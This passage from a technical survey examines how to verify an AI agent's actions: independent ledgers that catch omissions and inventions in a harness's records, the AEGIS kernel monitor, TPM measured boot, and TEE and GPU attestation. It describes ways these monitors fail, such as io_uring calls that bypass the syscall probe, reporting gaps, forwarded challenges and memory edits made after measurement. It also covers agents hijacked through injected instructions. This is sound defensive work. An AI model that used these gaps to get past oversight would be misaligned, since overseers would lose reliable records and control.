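In *Hearsay*, the second record was a ledger of calls to the model and actions on the harness's surroundings, neither of which a harness can avoid. Dai and colleagues compared this ledger with the harness's own record, counting entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as inventions. They set their rules in advance, then applied them to runs with a new model. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 clean ones.

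Careful reading was a poor substitute. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, one of the best AI readers caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, did worse, catching 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagging 10% of clean records.

The researchers ran the ledger themselves. In the purchasing case, it would run on the operator's machine, so the supplier would have no more reason to believe it than the harness's log. When another company hosts the model, it also sees every call. In the runs that Dai and colleagues checked, the provider's stored copies matched the ledger byte for byte, so a provider willing to release its copies could independently confirm the record of model calls. The provider still would not know what the harness did with the answers.

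The services that receive an agent's actions can also attest to those actions. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for the interaction it saw, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and publish it to a public log. A client could collect its suppliers' receipts and add up the month's spending without asking the operator, but the total would omit spending with any supplier that doesn't issue receipts. The design offers suppliers little, because they already know what they received and want to know what happened before that.

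### AEGIS, a monitor beneath the agent

A monitor can also check actions against rules while the agent runs. Li and colleagues' AEGIS system does this on a computing cluster where many users' jobs share machines and storage. It targets agents that have valid credentials but have started following an attacker's instructions.

Each agent starts with a profile of what its task requires, and AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number. The rules fall into five kinds:

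- data access, such as which folders the agent may read and how much;
- network use, such as which addresses it may contact and how much it may send;
- tools, meaning which programs it may start;
- execution, including limits on time, memory and machines;
- data flow between projects and between agents.

A probe in the operating system's kernel then monitors the agent's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. The probe uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, and covers six calls: opening a file, reading, writing, connecting, sending, and starting a program. Every second, a collector on the same machine signs a bundle containing the list of accesses, the data volumes and a hash of the agent's process state, and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a machine can't withhold its reports.

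The verifier compares each bundle with the profile and gives a verdict on a scale from compliant to critical. It also compares agents with one another, and if one writes to a file that another reads shortly afterwards, it treats the two actions as a possible hidden channel. Depending on the verdict, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

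Li and colleagues tested a working AEGIS system on one server with four attacks. In three of them, the malicious instructions arrived through a shared data file, a temporary folder shared with another user, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. This delay mostly reflects the test design, since the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds. An attack that begins just after a report would go unnoticed for nearly a full interval, which is long enough for an agent to place an order.

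In a separate simulation, the team switched off parts of the verifier one at a time. AEGIS detected all four attacks with its "signatures" and three of the four (75%) without them. These signatures are text patterns typical of known prompt injections, not cryptographic signatures, and are off by default. The 75% depends on volume limits, checks for sensitive files and the comparison between agents. Rules about file paths alone caught nothing. Because the designers built the four attacks themselves, the percentages show which component catches which attack but are weak evidence of how often AEGIS would catch a new one.

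The false-alarm test covered six harmless workflows with 42 actions and produced no alerts. If the actions were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 7%. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting, but the probe added 28% to the running time in a worst-case test that only read files.

AEGIS depends on an uncompromised kernel, scheduler and verifier, and an uncompromised collector on each machine. These are reasonable assumptions for a university that runs its own cluster and worries about hijacked agents. The supplier cannot make them, because the purchasing agent's operator administers the machine and could replace the probe with a program that always reports good behaviour.

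Monitoring system calls also has limits. An order for 40,000 euros and one for 400,000 both look like an encrypted message to an approved address, so a kernel probe cannot enforce the client's spending rule. Programs can also use a Linux interface called io_uring to read files and send data without making the individual calls that the probe counts. A designer who copies AEGIS would need to block io_uring or monitor it too.

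### Timing as a root of trust

Timing-based attestation is designed to work without secret keys or special chips. The verifier sends the machine a random challenge and measures how long the machine takes to compute a checksum over its own memory. If malicious code occupies part of that memory, the machine must keep the original contents elsewhere to compute the correct checksum, and fetching them takes extra time.

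SWATT and Pioneer, two early systems, used checksum loops of this kind, reading memory in a pseudo-random order. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, object that neither could prove how much extra work an attacker might hide within the time allowed. Gligor and Woo supplied such a proof in 2019 for an abstract machine modelled on real processors. Their checksum is

C(v) = Σᵢ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p, for i from 0 to d

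where vᵢ is the i-th word of memory, x is a random number, p is a prime, and ⊕ combines two words bit by bit. The machine calculates each sᵢ from k further random numbers that arrive with the challenge. It starts with the last word, multiplies the running total by x, adds the next word, and repeats. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Gligor and Woo proved that a correct answer takes at least k + 22 words of memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. They call the scheme unconditional because it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

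Doku and Dinda built a version for a small ARM board. The board first restores a saved, known-good state, then runs the checksum 500 times over 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory while a separate microcontroller, connected by a serial cable, times it. Clean runs took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. The simulated attacker swapped one word in and out on each pass, which added about 4 milliseconds when the word went to main memory and about 1 millisecond when it went to a faster input/output region. Over 50 runs of each kind, two of the three statistical tests made no errors. The third missed no attacks but flagged 9% of clean runs when tested against the attack that used the faster region.

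The verifier must detect a timing difference of about one part in ten thousand, so it needs to know exactly how long an untampered machine would take. Doku and Dinda measure the expected time on an identical board and fix the processor's clock speed, because a faster chip could hide the delay that tampering causes. The connection has to be short and steady because delays on the internet often vary by more than a millisecond. It also has to be direct, or the tampered machine could pass the challenge to a clean or faster one and return that machine's answer.

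A GPU server is a poor fit for this method. One pass over the board's 4 gigabytes of main memory took nearly 29 minutes, so a terabyte would take about five days at that rate. A server processor is faster but still has to wait for each word to arrive from memory. At roughly 100 nanoseconds per random read, a terabyte would take more than three hours, during which the agent could not work. The statistical evidence was also weaker in the full-memory experiment, where one of the two tests did not separate tampered from clean runs at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097).

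The method requires the owner to trust or disable every device that can write to memory directly, including the GPU. The GPU also keeps the model's weights in its own memory, which a checksum on the main processor does not cover. Doku and Dinda expect trouble on ordinary server processors too, because built-in firmware can interrupt them at any time and outsiders cannot inspect it. Their proof of cleanliness also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, but the purchasing agent's operator owns the server.

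The timing check is more plausible for a small management controller on the server's circuit board. An owner who suspects malware and can attach a verifier by cable could use the check to see whether a restored controller is clean. The check would not let a supplier in another city determine which model is running.

### Which adversaries these anchors withstand

| Anchor | What it can establish | Withstands | Fails against |
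|---|---|---|---|
| Model's statement | The output contained that sentence | Nobody | Anyone who can influence the prompt or edit the output |
| Signed hash chain, key in a file | The entries are as the key holder signed them | Outsiders who cannot reach the key | The operator, the cloud host, and an agent whose tools can read the file |
| Signed hash chain, key in an HSM | The same, and the key has stayed in the module | Intruders, once they lose access | The operator, and anyone else while they can call the module |
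| Public log | The entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since | An operator who rewrites history after publishing | An operator who publishes false entries or leaves some out |
| Outside monitor or second record | Which actions passed the observed point, and whether they kept to the rules | A hijacked agent, and the operator if someone else runs the monitor | Whoever administers the monitor, and actions that take another route |
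| Timing check | The memory held the expected contents during the check | Malicious software, even if it has every key | Anyone who can alter the hardware or the connection |

The client can get most of what it wants from the methods in this table. If the agent can pay only through the client's bank account, the bank's record covers all the agent's purchases, and the operator cannot edit it. The client can use the agent's signed log to investigate individual orders, and the public log to stop the operator from rewriting that history after a dispute begins.

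The supplier gets much less, because no outside party observed what happened inside the operator's machine when the harness handled the order. The supplier still needs a component in that machine whose reports the operator cannot falsify.

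## Security chips and measured boot

Many servers already contain a candidate for the root of trust, a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Its usefulness depends on recording each program's hash in the chip before that program runs, so that a malicious program cannot erase the record of its own start.

### The chain of measurements

A TPM stores hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" it, which means that the chip joins the register's current value to a new digest, hashes the two together, and stores the result:

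PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

Restarting the machine clears the registers. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) assumes that software cannot change them any other way.

In the start-up sequence described earlier, each stage extends a register with the next stage's digest before handing over control. The read-only code records the main firmware's digest, the firmware records the bootloader's, and the bootloader records the kernel's.

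Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose H multiplies the old value by 3, adds the digest, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the digests 12, 45 and 30, and the register starts at 0.

| Boot | Digests in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12, 45, 30 | 12 | 81 | 79 |
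| Altered bootloader | 12, 46, 30 | 12 | 82 | 82 |
| Bootloader and kernel in the wrong order | 12, 30, 45 | 12 | 66 | 49 |

A verifier that expects 79 will detect both deviations. Under the toy rule, however, the altered bootloader could avoid detection by reporting the kernel's digest as 27 instead of 30, since 3 × 82 + 27 = 273 and the register would end at 79. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a digest that produces the expected value.

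Measured boot records the software that starts but does not block any of it. Secure boot, a separate feature, stops the machine when a stage lacks an approved signature. Sailer and colleagues chose to record because each remote checker may have different requirements, and a machine that could not start unless it met all of them would be easy to disable.

A long chain also contains a lot of code that has to be free of bugs. Kauer's *OSLO* describes attacks on systems whose chain begins at power-on and proposes using a dynamic root of trust, a feature of newer processors. A special instruction (skinit on AMD processors) makes the processor measure a small loader and start it in a protected state, long after the machine has booted. The chain then no longer includes the firmware or the original bootloader. Kauer's loader was the first publicly available one to use AMD's instruction.

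### The event log, the keys and the quote

From a final value of 82, the verifier can tell that something differs from the approved boot, but not what. The machine therefore keeps an event log, which lists the digests in order with a description of each. According to the Trusted Computing Group's draft, this log needs no protection. If the operator changes the bootloader's digest in the log to 45, the verifier repeats the calculation from the log and gets 79, which doesn't match the 82 signed by the chip.

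The log also makes updates manageable. The documentation for Keylime (2026), an open-source attestation system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, calls fixed register values fragile because they change with every new version of the firmware, bootloader or kernel. It recommends a policy that examines the log entries instead. Such a policy could, for example, accept any kernel from a list.

On a TPM, the manufacturer's certificate covers a permanent endorsement key, not the attestation key that signs quotes, so the verifier needs proof that both keys are in the same chip. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) describes how a registration server gets that proof. The server checks the endorsement certificate, picks a random secret, and encrypts both the secret and a hash of the public attestation key to the endorsement key. The chip releases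 the secret only if it holds the private halves of both keys. The machine then uses the secret to compute a keyed hash of its name, and the server accepts the attestation key if that hash is correct.

The verifier sends each nonce with a list of the registers that the quote should cover. Schear and colleagues say a single signature takes 500 milliseconds or more. At that speed a chip could sign at most 7,200 quotes an hour, so a server hosting many busy agents would have to cover several orders with one quote.

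### Measuring files after the machine has started

Standard boot measurements end at the bootloader, so they don't cover the purchasing agent's harness, which starts long after the kernel. Sailer and colleagues extended the measurements to applications by changing the Linux kernel, and Linux's current Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) descends from their work. Their kernel hashes each program or library before running it, adds the hash to a list in the kernel's memory, and extends a register. To save time, it hashes a file again only if the file may have changed.

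A running system loads programs in a nearly random order, so the register has no single correct final value. The verifier recomputes the value from the list, then checks each entry against its reference values. The lists were short, with about 250 entries on a typical web server and fewer than 500 on one author's workstation. In a test, the researchers attacked a clean machine with a rootkit, a package of malicious programs for keeping control of a computer. The rootkit replaced the system's logging program, so the list gained a second entry for that program with a different hash.

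Agents fit this scheme less well than web servers do. A kernel can recognise a compiled program because its file is loaded as executable, but an interpreter such as Python opens a script as an ordinary file. Under the 2004 rules, the list would show an approved Python interpreter but not the harness it was running. Sailer and colleagues modified one interpreter, the bash shell, to request a measurement of each script before running it. IMA can now also follow a policy that measures ordinary files as programs open them. Red Hat's *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement* describes a signed policy supplied with the operating system for use with tools such as Keylime. Anyone who deploys such a policy for an agent should check that the harness's scripts, the tool code and the prompt file appear in the list.

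Model weights are also data files. IMA can measure them, or the program that loads the model can hash them and extend a separate register, whose value is then predictable. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second adds 70 seconds to startup. The loader has to extend the register before it passes the weights on, and its own hash has to be in the list already. Otherwise a dishonest loader could submit the approved model's hash and then load a cheaper model without leaving a trace.

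A similar comparison inside the agent's own software would be much weaker. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulates a monitor that compares the model, the tools and the prompt's hash with approved versions just before each run and blocks the run if any differs. The monitor doesn't measure the host or sign the result, so an operator who can edit the monitor can remove the comparison.

### Sokolov's experiment

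Sokolov's 2026 trial followed this pattern with an emulated TPM on one developer's workstation. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3, using register 3 for the digest that represented the model. A small program then evaluated the four cases in place of a full verifier.

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Result of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing | Signature valid, nonce fresh, registers match | Attested |
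| Swapped model | The digest in register 3 | Signature valid, registers differ from the reference | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The nonce, while reusing the first case's quote | Nonce check fails | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The recorded outcome, while reusing the first case's quote | Quote check fails | Rejected before any verdict on the platform |

The same tool checks the nonce and the outcome, so a working verifier might not reliably distinguish an old quote from a forged outcome. It should refuse the order in either case.

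Sokolov's scheme combines the verdict on the platform with a second verdict, which classifies the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate based on the agent's record and a policy. The trial covered only three of the nine possible combinations, because the action in its invented record was always authorised. Sokolov considers "authorised but contested" the most interesting failure, because the record looks proper but the hardware evidence contradicts it.

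The trial gives no hardware guarantee, because anyone who controls the computer running the emulator can copy its keys from memory. Sokolov also notes that the record did not come from a real agent, that the trial tested only one way for evidence to expire, and that the match between its verdict terms and the draft IETF vocabulary is provisional. Sokolov's proposed next step is to use a real TPM or TEE, a complete verifier and a model that is actually measured.

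Even with those improvements, according to Sokolov, a checker would also need the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and an identical numerical environment to reproduce the output, because parallel hardware can round the same sum differently.

### Checking continuously

A quote taken at start-up soon goes out of date. With Keylime, a small service on each machine answers repeated challenges from a verifier. The verifier compares the boot log with a policy and the IMA list with approved hashes or signatures. Schear and colleagues report that their version detected a violation in as little as 110 milliseconds and could verify up to 2,500 quotes a second. The 110-millisecond figure presumably comes from a virtual TPM, since they cite half a second for a physical chip. In practice, the delay before detection depends mostly on how often the verifier sends a challenge.

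When a machine fails a check, Keylime's verifier sends a signed revocation notice to the other machines, which can then block the failed machine or reject its certificates. Sending the notice to the failed machine does little, because its software may ignore it. Keylime can also withhold a secret until a machine passes a check. The secret's owner splits the decryption key into two shares and sends one directly to the machine, and the verifier sends the other only after the machine passes. A client could deliver the agent's order-signing key this way, but a machine that later fails still has the key, so suppliers must also learn of the revocation.

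By default, Keylime's verifier connects to each machine. In an experimental mode, the machine opens the connection instead, which suits operators whose firewalls block incoming traffic. The verifier still chooses the nonce and sets a deadline for the answer.

Frequent checks leave a gap if the machine can restart between them. Even if the supplier gets good quotes both before and after the order, the operator could have started altered software after the first quote, placed the order, and rebooted into the approved software before the second. Sailer and colleagues propose including in the measurements a counter that increases with every restart and never decreases. The supplier then checks that the second measurement list begins with the entire first list. If it does, the machine did not restart, and any program loaded between the quotes appears in the second list.

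### What the registers do not cover

A register describes files as they were when software measured them. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated that an attacker with sufficient privileges can change loaded code and data afterwards. The registers stay the same, and the chip goes on signing them. The purchasing agent's operator could use this gap to switch off the spending check in the running harness's memory.

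Part of the gap can be closed. Sailer and colleagues' kernel detects attempts to write to a measured file still in use or directly to the kernel's memory. When it detects one, it extends the register with a random number and then discards the number, so no list can match the register until the next restart. An operator who uses a debugger to edit the harness also has to load the debugger, which then appears in the list. A supplier could therefore require a system image with no debugger, remote login or general-purpose shell. However, an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program may load no new file. Isolating running code, which the next section covers, protects against some of these changes.

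Only part of the prompt can be measured. IMA can hash a fixed system prompt stored in a file, but nobody can supply reference values for the text that the harness adds while the agent runs. Sailer and colleagues had the same problem with their web server's incoming requests and order database.

Measured boot is even less able to attest the model's reasoning, because the reasoning consists of numbers and text computed during a run, and there is no file to compare them with. Much of this computation runs on a GPU, to which the loader has copied the weights. The TPM's registers hold a hash of the weights file on disk, which doesn't show what is in the GPU's memory or whether the GPU's firmware is genuine. The GPU has to supply separate evidence for that.

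### A genuine chip in another machine

An operator can also answer the challenge with a different computer. Suppose it owns two servers, one with the approved software and a genuine TPM, and one with the altered agent. The altered server receives the supplier's nonce and forwards it to the clean server, whose chip signs it. The signature, nonce, register values and endorsement certificate are all correct, but the reply describes the clean server instead of the one running the altered agent.

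Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that puts its eggs in other birds' nests. In his example, malware on a user's computer forwards the challenge to a TPM that the attacker owns. He traced the problem to an assumption that verifiers make without noticing:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

The assumption is that if computer c claims to contain TPM t, then it does. The endorsement certificate does not support this, because it shows that the key belongs to some genuine TPM but not where that TPM is.

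Cutting the computer off from the network may not stop the attack, because an attacker with physical possession of a TPM may be able to extract its private key and put it in the malware, which can then answer without a connection. Measuring the response time doesn't work. Parno notes that a TPM of the period took half a second or more to sign, with wide variation, and a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times in half a second.

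He therefore replaces the assumption with one in which a trusted person vouches for the chip's location:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

A manufacturer could, for instance, print a hash of the chip's public key on the computer's case, and the user could check it against the key that signed the quote. Parno thought a dedicated socket for connecting directly to the chip would be safest, but that manufacturers were unlikely to agree on one.

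A supplier in another city can't read a label or plug in a cable. It could accept a certificate from the server's manufacturer that links the TPM to a particular machine, or have the data centre's staff register the TPM's key when they install the server. A defence that depends less on location is to have the approved harness generate the order-signing key and to include that key's hash in the quote. The altered server then cannot sign an order itself. It would have to send the order to the clean server, where the harness would apply the spending check before signing.

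These defences still require physical security. In Parno's model, a TPM is untrustworthy if its computer is not physically secure, because its designers protected it only against software attacks to keep the cost down. For a 40,000-euro order, the supplier might accept the risk that the operator opens its own server, but it should not assume that the chip prevents this.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

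"Our servers have TPMs" can refer to several arrangements, which differ in who can get at the attestation key.

| Kind | Where the key is | Who could get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | In a separate chip on the circuit board | The chip's maker, or someone with the skill and access to attack the chip |
| Firmware TPM | In a protected part of the main processor or chipset, which runs the TPM as software | The processor's maker, or someone who finds a flaw in that protected part |
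| Virtual TPM in the host's software | In the memory and storage of the cloud host | The cloud host's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges |
| Virtual TPM inside a TEE | In memory that the processor isolates from the host | Someone who breaks the TEE or the virtual TPM's own code |

A discrete TPM chip protects keys in its own hardware, but its connection to the processor is exposed on the board and can be attacked, as a later section describes. A firmware TPM avoids this exposed connection but depends more heavily on the processor maker's code.

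A virtual TPM gives each virtual machine its own registers and keys, which a single physical chip could not easily do. But it is only as trustworthy as the layer that runs it, because a dishonest host can read the key or copy the whole virtual TPM to another machine. Schear and colleagues accept part of this risk by treating the cloud provider as "semitrusted". They assume some of its administrators may be malicious, but that the provider does not deliberately install a hypervisor designed to spy on customers' memory.

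*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that keeps the virtual TPM out of the host's reach by running it inside a confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine within a TEE), alongside a small trusted monitor. The processor's attestation report includes a measurement of the monitor. As other components load, Omega extends their hashes into the virtual TPM, compares them with reference values stored in the monitor, and stops the boot if any hash doesn't match. When a user sends a nonce, Omega includes it in the processor's report, along with the hashes of a separate GPU report and of a key for setting up an encrypted connection. The user receives both reports and the virtual TPM's measurements. The processor's TEE is the root of trust in this design, and the virtual TPM, which relies on it, only keeps a convenient record of the measurements.

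Because the supplier suspects the operator, it may do better with a virtual TPM at a large cloud company, which the operator cannot physically access, than with a discrete chip in the operator's server room. The supplier then has to trust the cloud company, which probably has little to gain from a forged purchase order. The arrangement fails if the operator and the cloud company are the same business.

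### Open designs for the root

Outsiders usually can't inspect the design of a TPM or the first code a processor runs. Two open-source projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, aim to change this. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, such as a server processor or a GPU. The block contains fixed start-up code, measures the chip's firmware, and signs the measurements with keys tied to that chip. Caliptra's second major version, announced in October 2024, adds signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan with partners in 2019. It began as a design for a separate security chip and now also has a version that can be built into larger chips. The chip maker Nuvoton began producing OpenTitan chips in early 2025.

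By 2026 both projects had moved beyond research prototypes, but a buyer still has to ask whether a particular server contains one of these designs, which version it has, and whether an outside verifier can obtain its signed measurements. An open design lets independent engineers look for flaws in the root of trust, which helps against a careless or dishonest equipment maker, the hardest adversary to detect. However, it does not show that the factory built the published design unchanged or protected the keys used to sign endorsements. The measurements also do not extend past the firmware, so before the supplier can learn anything about the purchasing agent, the operator of a Caliptra-based server still needs a measured kernel, something like IMA, and a loader that hashes the weights.

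## Trusted execution environments on processors and GPUs

After a measured boot, someone who controls the host can still change the purchasing agent's harness in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes most of this gap. The processor sets aside memory that the host's software cannot read or change, and hashes what goes into that memory at launch. The processor's hardware and firmware then sign the hash, so the verifier does not need a separate chip.

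On recent server processors, the protected region is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each one a temporary encryption key, and that a circuit in the memory controller encrypts that machine's data on the way to the memory chips. The host still schedules the virtual machine and carries its network and disk traffic. Disks and network cards cannot reach the protected memory, so software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt outgoing data and leave it in a shared buffer.

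These protections guard against people outside the virtual machine, but they do not restrain the operator who builds its image. The supplier therefore still depends on measurements that cover the whole image.

### From launch to a released secret

Suppose the operator runs the purchasing agent in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server, using Intel's version of the technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The cloud host's untrusted hypervisor has to create the virtual machine. It passes the initial memory pages to the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The module measures these contents during creation, as *PAL\*M* (2026) describes. If the hypervisor supplies altered firmware, the measurement changes.

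The first memory pages often hold only the virtual machine's own firmware. That firmware then hashes the kernel and extends a runtime register with the result, using the same rule as a TPM. TDX provides four such registers. The disk is too large to hash at every start, so a common solution is to build a Merkle tree over it and put the root hash in the kernel's start-up settings, which the firmware measures. The kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it, so the measurement also covers the harness and tool code on the disk.

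When the verifier's nonce n arrives, software in the virtual machine generates a key pair with public key pk and asks for a report. The processor computes a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only a holder of the same secret key can make or check:

MAC(c, M ‖ d), with d = H(n ‖ pk)

Here c is a secret that stays in the processor, and M contains the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX module. Nobody outside the machine has c, so an outsider cannot check this code. A small Intel program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, therefore has the processor check it and then signs the same contents with an attestation key k:

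Sign(k, M ‖ d)

The certificate chain for k starts with Intel's root key, which signs an intermediate certificate. The intermediate key signs a certificate for this processor at its current firmware level, and the processor's key certifies k.

The verifier checks the certificates, measurements and nonce as it would for a TPM's quote. A careful verifier also checks the firmware version, since a genuine processor with old firmware may have known vulnerabilities. It also checks the flag for debug mode, in which the host can read and change the virtual machine's memory even if all the hashes are correct.

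The check becomes useful when something valuable depends on it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design in which the model's weights arrive encrypted, and a key broker service releases the decryption key only after the virtual machine has passed attestation. The broker can encrypt that key to pk, so that only the virtual machine that made the report can open it. Otherwise, an operator could present a good report and have the key sent somewhere else. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same point about connections, where a client that has a report on an environment still needs proof that its data goes to that environment.

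As with Keylime, the client could deliver the order-signing key this way. The client would have to run the broker itself, because an operator running the broker could give the key to any software.

### Five platforms and their signers

The main platforms differ in how much they isolate and in whose word the verifier takes at the end of the chain.

| Platform | What it isolates | Code to trust besides the agent's own | Whose root the chain ends at, and who could forge without breaking a chip |
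|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application, called an enclave | Processor microcode and a few small Intel enclaves | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The guest's firmware and operating system, the TDX module, the quoting enclave | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The guest's firmware and operating system, the firmware of AMD's security processor | AMD |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The guest's firmware and operating system, a realm manager, the lowest layer of system firmware | The company that makes the chip or server, which is usually not Arm |
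| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented server | The enclave's operating system, Amazon's hypervisor, cards and firmware | Amazon |

Forough and colleagues say SGX has the narrowest boundary of the platforms they survey. An enclave could hold just the spending check and the order-signing key, perhaps a few thousand lines of code that an auditor could read in a week. The rest of the harness would run outside and could give the enclave a false amount, but the enclave would sign only an order for that amount, so a supplier who compares the signed figure with the invoice would lose nothing. However, the attestation report would not cover the model, and developers normally have to split an application to fit it into an enclave. *EnclaveX* (2026) avoids the rewriting by using SCONE, a framework that runs unmodified applications in enclaves, but this puts more code inside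 the enclave.

A confidential virtual machine can run the whole agent without modification. The supplier then depends on the security of an entire operating system, and an attacker who exploits a single bug in it can get in without changing the launch measurement. If the cloud host supplies the guest's firmware, the verifier also needs a reference value for code that the operator did not write and may not be able to inspect.

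AMD's security processor signs reports itself, normally with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. After a rollback to older firmware, the processor derives a different key. That key's certificate states the older version, so the verifier can detect the rollback.

Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a genuine chip can forge reports too. Researchers have done this on real servers in attacks such as TEE.fail, which the next section covers.

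Nitro Enclaves are a separate case because Amazon designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor, runs the data centre and signs the attestation document. An enclave has no disk, login or network connection, only a local channel to the server it runs on. The operator who rents that server cannot look inside the enclave, so the design protects against an operator the supplier distrusts. It does not protect against Amazon, which could alter the hypervisor and still sign a document with the measurements of the unaltered image. With TDX or SEV-SNP in the same data centre, Amazon would have to attack the chip or get help from its maker. This difference matters most to a supplier that competes with Amazon's own shop. Nitro Enclaves have also lacked GPUs, so a large model would have to run elsewhere.

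### Adding a GPU

A large model runs on a GPU, outside the processor's protected memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes little about the mode's internals, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed them on an H100 by adding probes to the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls in the closed parts.

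Each GPU has an identity key, burned into fuses during manufacture, that only a security processor inside the GPU can use. A hierarchy of keys in the silicon links this key to an attestation key. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU signs it together with measurements of its firmware and settings, and the verifier compares the measurements with expected "golden" values, as *EnclaveX* describes. A match shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in confidential mode with known firmware. It does not identify the model, because the measurements do not cover the weights.

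The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine also agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive keys from this secret to protect commands and data on the connection between the processor and the GPU, where the host or a probe could otherwise read them.

Accounts differ on whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, describes it as encrypted. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to work on them, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe a firewall that blocks access without encrypting the memory. Their accounts fit the measurements better, since work that stays inside the GPU hardly slows down in confidential mode. The data's protection against someone with physical access therefore depends on how hard it is to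 open the GPU package without destroying it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

A GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that the GPU serves. The operator could therefore fetch a good report from an idle GPU in confidential mode while the agent used an ordinary one, which is the cuckoo attack again. Evidence linking the GPU to the virtual machine has to come from the processor's side, so *C8s* treats the processor as the trust anchor. The measured software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and report, opens the encrypted session with that GPU, and sends work only to it. As in Omega, the software also places a hash of the GPU's report in the data that the processor signs, and the verifier checks that the hash matches.

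A matching hash by itself shows only that the virtual machine had a copy of the GPU's report. The verifier can conclude that the agent's work went to this GPU if someone has read the measured software and found that it will not use a GPU without such a session.

This arrangement also fixes a weakness of the measured boot, where the loader hashed the weights file on disk but nothing showed what reached the GPU. In a confidential virtual machine, the measured loader can hash the weights in protected memory and send those same bytes over the encrypted link, so the host cannot substitute others.

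A model that needs several GPUs also depends on the connections between those GPUs. On Hopper, the host gives a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer, while on a Blackwell B300 server it can divide eight GPUs among customers in sets of one, two, four or eight. The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the connections. Yin and Wang found that a customer's evidence covers neither this program nor the routing tables it writes. The customer can see that the connections are healthy but cannot verify the routing.

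Outsiders cannot audit the GPU's root of trust as they can audit Caliptra and OpenTitan. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They point out that both processors are within the trusted boundary, so the security argument is the same either way.

### Measured overheads

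Three benchmarks from 2026, all using Intel TDX, found that confidential mode reduced throughput by between about 1% and 39%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) comes from employees of a Mozilla company, who rented their server from Google. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and Yin and Wang's benchmark come from employees of companies that offer confidential computing and would like the overhead to be small.

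| Benchmark | GPU | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests a second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Continuous text generation | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Continuous text generation | 27.6% |
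| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once, unmodified serving software | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 32 at once, ten mixes of prompt and answer length, patched software | 1.2% (median) |
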